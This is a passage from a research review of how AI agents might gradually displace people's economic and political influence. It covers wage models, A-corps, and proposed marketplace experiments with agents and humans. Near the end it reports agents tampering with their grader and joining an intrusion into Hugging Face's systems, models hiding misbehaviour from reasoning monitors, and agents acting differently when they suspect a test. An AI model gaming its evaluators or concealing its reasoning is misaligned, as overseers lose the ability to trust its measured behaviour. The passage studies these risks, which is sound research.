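A state that holds back from using AI could suffer more from competition than a firm would. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders will conclude that faster, potentially cheaper systems should replace human operators, and that refusing to adopt them may look irresponsible. Operations then become too complex for people to oversee meaningfully. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this dependence on AI becomes hard to reverse because a country that removed AI from its armed forces would endanger its security.

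*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that AI's success in business does not show that it will do military work better in general. AI has succeeded mostly in business, where data are plentiful. War is chaotic and reliable data are hard to get, so the conditions that help AI succeed in business may not hold on a battlefield. This objection is weaker for jobs such as supply and maintenance, which resemble commercial work.

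A second objection is that, even if AI is faster, speed may not be what a country needs. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that human control helped avoid nuclear war, and asks whether military AI could allow the kind of disobedience people are capable of. A person who refuses an order makes an army less efficient by the usual measures, but may save it from disaster. Two rival states could both gain by keeping such people, provided each could check that the other had done so.

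### What comparative advantage promises

Economists have a standard reply to the claim that superior AI would leave people without work. Even someone who is worse at every task can benefit from trade by specialising in what they are least bad at. This is the principle of comparative advantage. Here are made-up figures for two tasks in a purchasing department:

| Output per hour | Contracts | Supplier reviews |
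|---|---|---|
| An agent | 100 | 10 |
| A person | 1 | 2 |

The agent is a hundred times as productive as a person at contracts but only five times as productive at reviews. Suppose a contract sells for $1 and the firm can't get any more agents. A person who writes contracts produces $1 an hour. If the person spends that hour on two reviews instead, the agent saves 12 minutes, enough to write 20 more contracts. The firm and the person therefore both gain if the firm hires the person to do reviews at any wage between $1 and $20 an hour.

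The high wage depends on the shortage of agents. If the firm can run another copy, it no longer has to take an agent away from writing contracts. It compares the person's wage with the cost of 12 more minutes of computing. The most it will pay is

highest wage = (person's output / agent's output in the same task) × cost of an agent-hour

| Cost of an agent-hour | Highest hourly wage for reviews |
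|---|---|
| $100 | $20 |
| $50 | $10 |
| $10 | $2 |
| $1 | $0.20 |

If an agent does five times as much review work per hour as a person, someone who needs to earn $10 an hour can't live on that work once an agent-hour costs less than $50. Comparative advantage still holds when an agent-hour costs $1, but the firm would then hire people to do reviews only for less than 20 cents an hour. The principle guarantees that some trade benefits both sides, but the wage may be too low to live on.

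Cheap agents also make many goods cheaper. When an agent-hour costs $1, a contract costs a cent, so 20 cents still buys 20 contracts. But the prices of food, housing and energy may not fall as far, because they require land and other scarce resources, some of which data centres also need. In the example, a person can live on their wages only if their upkeep costs no more than a fifth of the cost of running an agent. The planner in the earlier energy illustration faced the same comparison when it counted a person's full upkeep.

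The predicted fall in wages depends on companies being able to add agents quickly. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, estimate that an AI lab could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold once it had trained a system that could fully replace its employees. Shortages of chips and electricity may slow this growth, and agents stay expensive while they are scarce. Wages could then rise for years before the shortage ended. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, the economist Wassily Leontief predicted in 1952 that labour would become less and less important. Labour still receives most of US output, so a plausible argument for falling wages can be wrong for decades.

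### Work that agents can't replace

The wage ceiling disappears for any task that agents can't do, for example because customers insist on a human performer or the law requires a human judge. As the earlier discussion of substitutes showed, human work keeps its value if nothing can be finished without it.

Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, argues that wages will fall to zero, but the paper's own equation supports the opposite conclusion. Its simplest model treats AI as a form of capital:

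output = *A* × (ordinary capital + AI capital)^α × (human labour)^β

In this formula α and β measure how strongly output responds to capital and to labour, and *A* is general productivity. A competitive firm pays a wage equal to what the last hour of work adds to output, which is

wage = β × output / human labour

If β is 0.6, workers as a group always receive 60% of output. If firms then cut human labour to a hundredth of its former level, the scarcity of the remaining labour raises the wage more than sixfold, and growth in AI capital raises it further.

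Stiefenhofer gets a zero wage by assuming that firms eventually need no human labour, which amounts to setting β to zero. The later claim that wages decline exponentially is also an assumption. In the formula, human work remains valuable only if β is positive, so the formula can't settle the dispute, which is about whether AI can do everything.

A small amount of work that agents can't do could support many people. Suppose 1,000 workers live in an economy that produces $100,000 a day, and 5% of spending goes to services that only people can provide. They earn $5 a day each. If agents raise output to $10 million a day and the share stays at 5%, they earn $500 each, even though the other 95% of the economy runs without them.

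Their prosperity depends on somebody continuing to spend that 5%. Stiefenhofer warns that mass unemployment would leave firms with nobody to buy their products. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes an economy in which production would continue anyway, because AI-run companies do most of the buying as well as the selling. A mine could sell metal to a factory that makes equipment for the mine. People would then lose their influence both as workers and as customers.

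### Income without influence

To replace lost wages, Stiefenhofer suggests a universal basic income, higher taxes on AI capital, and public or cooperative ownership of AI. All three could pay for the same standard of living, but they leave people with different amounts of influence.

Buyers who earn a wage can hurt a firm by refusing to work. Those who own shares can vote on who runs the company, if the vote has any effect. People who live on a basic income have nothing to withhold from the firms that pay for it. They can spend the money as they like, but they depend on a government to keep collecting and distributing it. *ARCHES* similarly argues that companies that no longer need people would have to provide social assistance for reasons other than people's economic output.

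Measures of income can also exaggerate the loss of influence. Stiefenhofer defines human economic power as people's share of all labour income, counting payments for AI labour as the AI's share. The index falls to zero when AI does all the work, even if every citizen owns an equal part of the AI and votes on how to use it. Those citizens would have no jobs, but they would still hold resources and might still make decisions.

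Cooperative ownership therefore protects participation better than a basic income, at least at first. Cooperatives still face competitive pressure, because one whose members meet to discuss each contract may lose business to one whose members let an agent decide. Members who let the agent decide would have little more say than the people who delegated in the collective-risk games.

### Resistance and its limits

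Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the assumption that people would let this happen. Jedlička argues that the many feedback loops in the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh all make the problem worse, and that the scenarios leave out negative feedback, in which harm provokes a reaction that limits it.

Workers have reacted this way many times before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička argues that the professionals whose jobs are now at risk may organise more effectively than earlier workers did. The public may also demand restrictions if it blames AI for lay-offs, even when a company actually cut jobs because of a bad investment.

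Countries may also take different paths. The European Union has traditionally protected workers, the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI, and the United States has relied more on voluntary rules. Jedlička therefore expects a branching future instead of the global and permanent disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The expectation of very powerful AI alone could provoke a conflict that changes how AI develops, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

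The same mechanisms can speed up the replacement of people. Workers whose jobs depend on AI companies have a reason to defend them, and people who become attached to AI companions may oppose restrictions. Jedlička accepts that the outcome is uncertain. Governments could suppress a revolt and strengthen the existing order, or the gradual scenario could unfold for years before unrest interrupts it. The machine-breakers show that people resist, but the direct effects of their resistance were often short-lived.

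Whether resistance can work depends on where its power comes from. The writers could stop production because studios needed scripts. A small made-up model shows why this matters. Let *x* be the share of human work that AI has already taken over, and suppose competition would add 10 percentage points a year if nobody resisted. Resistance grows with the number of people who have lost work, but strikes need people who still have jobs:

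yearly change in *x* = 0.10 − 0.5 × *x* × (1 − *x*)

Displacement stops at about 28%, where resistance exactly offsets the competitive pressure. If the pressure rises to 13 points a year, resistance never fully offsets it. Displacement slows to half a point a year when people have lost half of the work, and observers might think the strikers had won. Then it speeds up again because fewer people have any work to withhold.

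If people instead resist through votes and laws, which they keep when they lose their jobs, the term (1 − *x*) disappears, and displacement stops at 20% under the lower pressure and 26% under the higher one. Kulveit and colleagues expect political influence to fade along with economic usefulness, so the first version is closer to their view. Jedlička's objection is strongest if people can win lasting legal protection before their influence fades.

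The two accounts also disagree about force. Kulveit and colleagues suppose that AI would help a state's security services contain a revolution. Jedlička thinks they pass over the conflict too quickly. Past revolts often succeeded when soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, so replacing soldiers with machines could remove a long-standing limit on a government's power.

### Property and contracts for AI systems

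A different proposal is meant to let AI systems gain more from cooperating with people. In their earlier work on AI rights, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein describe a game between humanity and a capable AI whose goals conflict with people's. Each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone, and numbers represent how well each side does.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
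| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of 3,000. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AI systems the right to own property and make enforceable contracts. An AI that can rely on being paid has a reason to trade, and a war would end the trade.

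If peaceful trade adds more than 2,000 to each side's total, neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. At 100 a year, that would take more than 20 years of expected trade. Even then, a side that expected an attack would do better to attack, because it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade makes peace possible in this game, but both sides also have to trust that the peace will last.

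Under the proposal, a capable AI with conflicting goals does no better by fighting people than by dealing with them. This holds only if people keep offering the AI something worth more than it would gain by attacking. Comparative advantage ensures that human labour is worth something to an AI, but in the purchasing example the value of an hour's labour falls from $20 to 20 cents as agents become cheaper. People might still own land or power stations that the AI wants to use, but it would also gain these by attacking.

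A contract also needs an identifiable party who can lose something by breaking it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that AI agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish, so a court may not be able to tell which one caused harm. They propose the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a new kind of company that would be run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people. It could hold property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. Every valid action would have to carry the company's secure digital certificate, which would link the action to the owners.

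An A-corp would own the computing power its agents need, so a fine would leave them less able to pursue their goals. Its managers would therefore have reason to obey the law and keep control away from agents with different aims. Arbel and colleagues expect badly run A-corps to waste their resources and disappear, leaving companies that pursue coherent goals and respond to legal penalties.

This arrangement lets people remain owners but doesn't give them work, and the AI manager can take any lawful action without asking them. Owners could require the manager to get their approval for large contracts, but the same competition that replaced the human buyers would then put them at a disadvantage, because an A-corp that waits for its owner to wake up may lose the deal to one that doesn't. A law requiring every A-corp to get its owner's approval would remove that disadvantage within one country,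 though companies elsewhere could still close their deals overnight.

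## Tests that could tell the explanations apart

Suppose a firm has handed most of its purchasing to agents but still employs fifty buyers ten years later. The agents may need the buyers because some deals go better with a person involved. The agents' objective may include a term for human participation. Customers, regulators or repair staff may give more money or help to agents that work with people. Or the designer may have reserved fifty places for people, regardless of what the agents would have chosen.

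All four explanations fit the same headcount today, but they predict different responses to change:

| What changes | Agents need people | The objective names people | People reward agents that include them | The designer fixed the places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents become as good as people at everything | Participation falls | No change | No change | No change |
| Every agent gets the same reward, whether or not it includes people | No change | No change | Participation falls | No change |
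| The objective loses its term for people | No change | Participation falls | No change | No change |
| The rule that reserves places lapses | No change | No change | No change | Participation falls |

The predictions assume that agents become as good as people but no better. If they become much better, a fixed bonus for including people may no longer be worth collecting, as in the earlier energy illustration. Repairs offered as a reward would also lose their value once agents could repair themselves, though money would not.

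A real firm may keep people for several reasons at once, and if it does, changing one factor at a time can give misleading results. In a hypothetical example, agents choose partners from a pool that is half human, so agents with no preference would give people 50% of the jobs.

| Share of jobs that go to people | Agents need people | Agents don't need people |
|---|---|---|
| Objective includes people | 95% | 93% |
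| Objective doesn't include people | 94% | 50% |

Removing only the need would lower participation by two points, and removing only the term for people would lower it by one. A researcher who saw just one of these results might conclude that the factor was unimportant. The large drop appears only when both are removed, so an experiment has to vary them together.

### A market in which people can lose their place

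Most of the cooperation experiments fixed the number of people in advance, but a laboratory could let it vary. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

Five agents run a workshop with a shared store of energy. The store doubles after each round, up to a limit of 100 units, as in GovSim. A job uses 5 units, so the agents can start ten jobs a round indefinitely. For each job, an agent picks a partner from a pool of ten real people and ten other agents. The partner decides how to do the job and earns a fixed wage, which they can save or spend on energy of their own. A session lasts 20 rounds.

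People aren't guaranteed work. If no agent picks them, the researchers still pay them a basic amount, which doesn't count as participation, and they can offer their services again in the next round.

To vary the agents' dependence on people, the researchers attach a useful hint to each job, such as which supplier will deliver late. In half of the sessions only people see the hints, and a job done without its hint fails half the time. In the other sessions every partner sees them. The researchers use hints rather than a task that agents can't do because the next model might be able to do that task.

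The agents' objective also varies. Under the throughput objective, they score a point for each finished job. Under the stock objective, they score a point for each unit of energy left after the round's work, but they must also finish six jobs a round, because agents that only had to save energy would do nothing. Each objective has a second version that adds a small bonus whenever a person makes the decision on a job.

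Both objectives give agents a reason to pick people who have hints. Ten attempts a round produce ten finished jobs with hints and about five without. Finishing six jobs takes 30 units of energy with hints and about 60 without, which is more than the store can sustain. If everyone sees the hints, neither objective favours people unless it includes the bonus. A large difference between the throughput and stock sessions would therefore be surprising and would suggest that agents respond to a goal's wording as well as its consequences.

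Four objectives and two levels of dependence make eight conditions. Ten sessions of each would take 800 people, fewer than the 1,152 in Wang and colleagues' experiment on the machine penalty.

Two additions test the remaining explanations. In the first, people divide a pot of money every five rounds among the agents that picked them, while in a comparison group the researchers divide the same amount equally among all agents. In the second, a rule reserves half of the jobs for people, then lapses without warning after round ten. If people still keep their jobs, the agents must have another reason to pick them, such as having learned who does good work.

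### Influence, resources and a way back

The main measure is the share of decisions in which human input changed the result. The researchers save the state of the market before each job and later rerun the job with an agent's decision in place of the person's. Because language models' outputs vary from run to run, the researchers also rerun the job with the person's decision left in. If the result changes in 30% of reruns without the person's decision and 10% with it, human input changed the result in roughly 20% of decisions. The measure would expose a workshop that collects the bonus by giving people decisions that don't matter.

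For groups that decide together, RAND proposes tracking decisive coalitions, which are sets of members who can settle a decision if they agree. A coalition is minimal if losing any one member would end that power. RAND proposes measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

In a council of three people and four agents that decides by majority, any four members form a minimal decisive coalition. If the four agents are copies of one model and always vote alike, they win every vote, even though 34 of the 35 possible minimal decisive coalitions include at least one person. In RAND's model, the end state of lost agency is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices, and such a council has reached that state in practice. A researcher who counts coalitions should therefore also check how often the agents disagree.

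The second measure is the share of money and energy that people hold at the end of a session, leaving out the basic payment.

The third is whether people can return. The researchers take all the people out of the pool for five rounds, let them back in, and count the rounds until they regain their former share of the jobs. RAND similarly recommends that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require them to maintain the necessary expertise. People won't forget how to do a job in five rounds, so the laboratory test measures only whether agents take them back. A firm would also have to check whether its staff can still do the work, for example by switching off the purchasing agents for a day.

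### Swapping a person for an equal agent

In the swap test, an agent that is just as good as a person competes for that person's place. The two see the same hints, earn the same wage and have the same record, and the researchers deliver both offers at the same moment. Agents that picked the person only for their work should now have no preference, while agents with a bonus for human decisions should still pick the person.

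Suppose agents make 400 choices between equal human and AI partners. If they have no preference, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points, so the human share should usually fall between 45% and 55%. If agents really pick people 57% of the time, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting the preference. If they pick people 55% of the time, the chance is about 50%.

However, language models may prefer one of two equally good options. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and each model saw every pair in both orders. Human research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing which description a person had written.

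| Chose the text by GPT-4 | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

People also preferred GPT-4's text for papers and films, so part of the models' preference may reflect better writing. *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines the bias as the amount by which the models' preference exceeds people's. This measure depends heavily on the human figures, which come from only 13 assistants, six for each type of item. It also showed no bias for film summaries by the older GPT-3.5, which models chose 56% of the time and people chose 57%. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

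The models seem to share a taste for AI prose, whichever model wrote it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analysed 21,828 of their choices and found little sign that they favoured their own writing. It estimates that they chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than their general tastes would predict, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

How people would be displaced depends on which explanation is right. If agents select against human prose, a person can have a model rewrite their offer and still do the work behind it. Laurito and colleagues call the price of access to such a model a "gate tax", which would fall hardest on people who can't afford it. If agents avoid anyone identified as human, rewriting won't help. The swap test should therefore vary who does the work, who wrote the offer, and whether the label is "human" or "AI". Some labels would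 have to be false, so participants should agree to that possibility beforehand.

*Not Birds of a Feather* (2026) held ability equal and tested whether agents choose partners with personalities like their own, using about 500 calls to a language model. Conscientious agents mostly chose vigilant and open agents over other conscientious ones. An agent's preference among equally able partners can thus depend on the personality in its instructions, so the swap test would have to keep that personality the same as well as ability.

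Żatuchin's re-analysis also suggests that the standard error of 2.5 points is too small. Results for different pairings of models had about four times the variance expected if every choice were independent. That would double the standard error to 5 points, making anything from 40% to 60% compatible with indifference.

Adding models would help more than collecting more choices from the same models. In Żatuchin's calculations for a five-model study, increasing the number of choices per pairing from 200 to 3,000 raised the chance of detecting a five-point preference for a model's own text from 66% to 85%. Using eight models with 200 choices per pairing did just as well.

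A result near 50% can also hide a strong preference. Imagine an agent that takes whichever offer comes first 80% of the time and picks the AI-written one in 90% of its other choices. If the AI-written offer comes first half the time, the agent will pick it only 58% of the time, as Laurito and colleagues point out. Such habits are common. In the runs where Żatuchin could check, the order of the texts typically decided about 40% of the items. Researchers should present each pair in both orders and separately report the choices that didn't change with the order.

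### Speed, losses and unnoticed disadvantages

In an ordinary market, offers arrive at different times. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets in which agents for up to 100 customers bought from agents for up to 300 businesses. When equally good proposals arrived one after another, the buying agents chose the first in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never the third. A person who needs a minute to reply would rarely come first, so agents could exclude people even if the agents had no preference about who they dealt with.

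To measure the effect of speed, researchers could repeat the swap test but let every reply arrive as soon as it is ready. If agents pick people 50% of the time when replies arrive together and 10% of the time when they don't, speed accounts for the drop. In that case, a waiting period before agents may accept an offer would protect people better than changing the agents' goals.

No people took part in these simulated markets, but Bansal and colleagues note that people could join directly or send an agent, so their open-source software could host the proposed experiment. Their results also suggest showing agents only a few candidates at a time, because the benefit to customers fell by 65% when Claude Sonnet 4 got 100 search results instead of three.

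Agents may also stay in a market when people would leave. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares markets of AI agents with an earlier human experiment that used the same rules. About 50% to 60% of human sellers took part, while agent participation was often close to 100%. Yet the agents' trade was much more concentrated, and some selling agents kept trading at a loss even though they could have stayed out and lost nothing.

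These were separate markets, so people and agents never competed for the same customers. If they did, agents that keep selling at a loss could drive out people who can't afford to. In the proposed experiment, partner agents should pay their own running costs and leave when their money runs out. The researchers should also report how the work is spread among people, since a healthy average could hide one busy person and nine with no work.

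Asking participants whether they have lost out isn't enough. In Project Deal, Anthropic ran its office marketplace four times in parallel, and in two of the runs it randomly gave some employees a weaker model. For the same item, a stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. But employees rated the stronger and weaker models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 employees who had the stronger model in one of those two runs and the weaker model in the other, 17 preferred their results with the stronger model and 11 preferred their results with the weaker one, a split that could easily be chance.

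Parallel runs of one market are also a good way to measure human influence. One employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one he already owned, because nobody could stop it. Another run that let people veto deals would show how many purchases they would change.

### Shutting down every copy at once

The shared-failure test concerns people's power to restore agents. At an unannounced point, the researchers shut down every workshop agent that runs on one model. The agents need a code to restart, and the researchers vary who holds it:

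- People hold the codes and can see which agents picked human partners.
- People hold the codes but restart agents by lottery.
- The agents hold their own codes.

If rewards keep people in the market, agents should pick people more often when people can see the record before choosing which agents to restart than when they choose by lottery. The agents depend on people for a restart in both cases, but including people doesn't improve an agent's chances in a lottery. Agents that hold their own restart codes should pick people no more often than agents in the lottery do. If a term in the objective keeps people in the market, agents should pick people equally often whoever holds the codes.

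Agents might also include people because they foresee the shutdown. Lo and Zhao's explanation requires no foresight, since lineages leave more copies when they help people. To separate planning from selection, the researchers could warn the agents of the shutdown in some sessions and not in others, and run each series for ten generations. They would start with agents whose instructions range from never picking people to always picking them, and copy the survivors' instructions into the next session. Planning should affect how often agents pick people in the first session with a warning, while selection should take several generations to have an effect but work even without a warning.

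As a further comparison, researchers could shut down the same number of agents one at a time. In Lo and Zhao's model, human restoration is much less valuable to a lineage when its members fail separately. If selection still favoured including people just as strongly, the insurance mechanism would probably not be the reason.

### Signs of lost influence in everyday use

Outside a laboratory, researchers can look for signs that people are losing influence, though they usually can't tell which explanation applies. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to hand over actions that depend on their values.

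The most common severe problem was a potential to distort beliefs, found in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day if there were 100 million conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, apparently sent them unchanged, and came back for the next one. These users sent the messages but made little of the decision about what to say, much like an approver who signs everything.

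A language model rated the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. They found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because people who regret what they did may never return to mention it.

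Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. This complicates the idea that human rewards keep people involved. If developers train models on such ratings, people may reward systems for making their decisions. The reward experiment should therefore include a version in which people rate how pleasant an agent was to deal with, instead of whether it gave them work.

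For organisations, RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, suggests tracking changes in how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system has authority over.

The override rate can fall because an agent makes fewer mistakes or because its human approver catches fewer of them. Suppose a purchasing agent makes a mistake in 10% of contracts and its approver catches half of those mistakes, so the approver overrides 5% of contracts. If a better agent makes mistakes in only 2%, an equally careful approver overrides 1%. The rate also falls to 1% if the agent doesn't improve and the approver starts catching only a tenth of its mistakes. A firm can tell the difference by planting known errors in the contracts. Out of 100 planted errors, the careful approver would catch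 about 50 and the careless one about 10.

Decision time is simpler to interpret. A buyer who approves 40 contracts in an eight-hour day has twelve minutes for each, while one who approves 400 has 72 seconds. A firm could track an agent's authority by listing the kinds of contract the agent can complete alone and noting when the list grows.

All three trends could look healthy while an agent decides which suppliers a buyer sees. Boudreaux considers this the subtlest way to lose influence, because people don't know what the AI left out. A firm could count how often its buyers choose a supplier that the agent hadn't listed, or sometimes give a buyer the full list and see whether the choice changes.

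RAND also recommends that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in high-stakes decisions. If such a rule applied to the firm with fifty buyers, the fact that the buyers kept their jobs would no longer be evidence that agents need or value them. Researchers would learn more from comparable firms that the rule doesn't cover.

### Prompts and agents that suspect a test

In the proposed experiment, the objective's term for human participation would be a sentence in a prompt. An agent that picks people after reading it is following an instruction, which may not predict well how a model would act on a goal acquired in training. The exact wording may also matter, as it did in Rehm's votes on exile. The researchers could write ten versions of each objective and check that the result holds across them. In other sessions, they could leave people out of the prompt and add the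 bonus to the score, so that agents have to discover that human decisions raise it.

Agents may also work out what the researchers are measuring. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. Lo and Zhao also cite research in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. An agent could similarly include people for show, so the researchers should keep the scoring system out of the agents' reach and run the market without internet access.

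Suspicion could also hide part of a real effect. Suppose agents would normally give people 80% of jobs with the term for people in their objective and 40% without it. If they suspect a test of their attitude to people, they might choose a person in half of the cases where they would have picked an agent. People's share would then rise to 90% and 70%, and the measured effect of the term would shrink from 40 points to 20.

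The researchers could describe the market to agents as a study in some sessions and as ordinary business in others. If the agents behaved differently, that would be evidence that being told about the study distorts the results. Similar behaviour would be weaker evidence against distortion, because agents might recognise a test under either description. Records from real marketplaces would be a useful check, although researchers have less control there.

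### From a few hours to many generations

Han and colleagues list as an open question how short behavioural experiments relate to long-run evolution. They propose experiments with people and AI that vary the share of AI agents, how transparent the agents are, and whether they coordinate. These experiments can measure how people and agents behave today, but a preference too small for them to detect could still decide the long-run outcome.

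Suppose agents pick another agent over an equally good person 51% of the time. Detecting this preference reliably would take about 20,000 independent choices, and a test with 400 would usually miss it. But if each round's choices determine who can stay for the next one, the ratio of agents to people would grow by about 4% a round. A pool that started with equal numbers of each would be 98% agents after 100 rounds.

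Rare events cause a similar problem. If a shared failure has a 2% chance of happening in each round, about two thirds of 20-round sessions will have none. The researchers can trigger failures to see how agents respond, but that doesn't measure how often failures happen in the world, and Lo and Zhao's results depend heavily on that frequency. Copying successful instructions for ten generations is also much simpler than real selection, in which companies retrain models, raise money and buy computing power.

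Experiments can still measure payoffs that the long-run models now have to assume. The researchers could record what people and agents earn from one another when people make up 80%, 50% and 20% of the market, and put the results into the replicator equation. They would need several mixes because people may earn more, or less, as they become rarer. They would also have to repeat the measurements with each new generation of AI models, because a rise in what agents earn from one another can be enough to displace people, as in the worked example with two types of negotiator.
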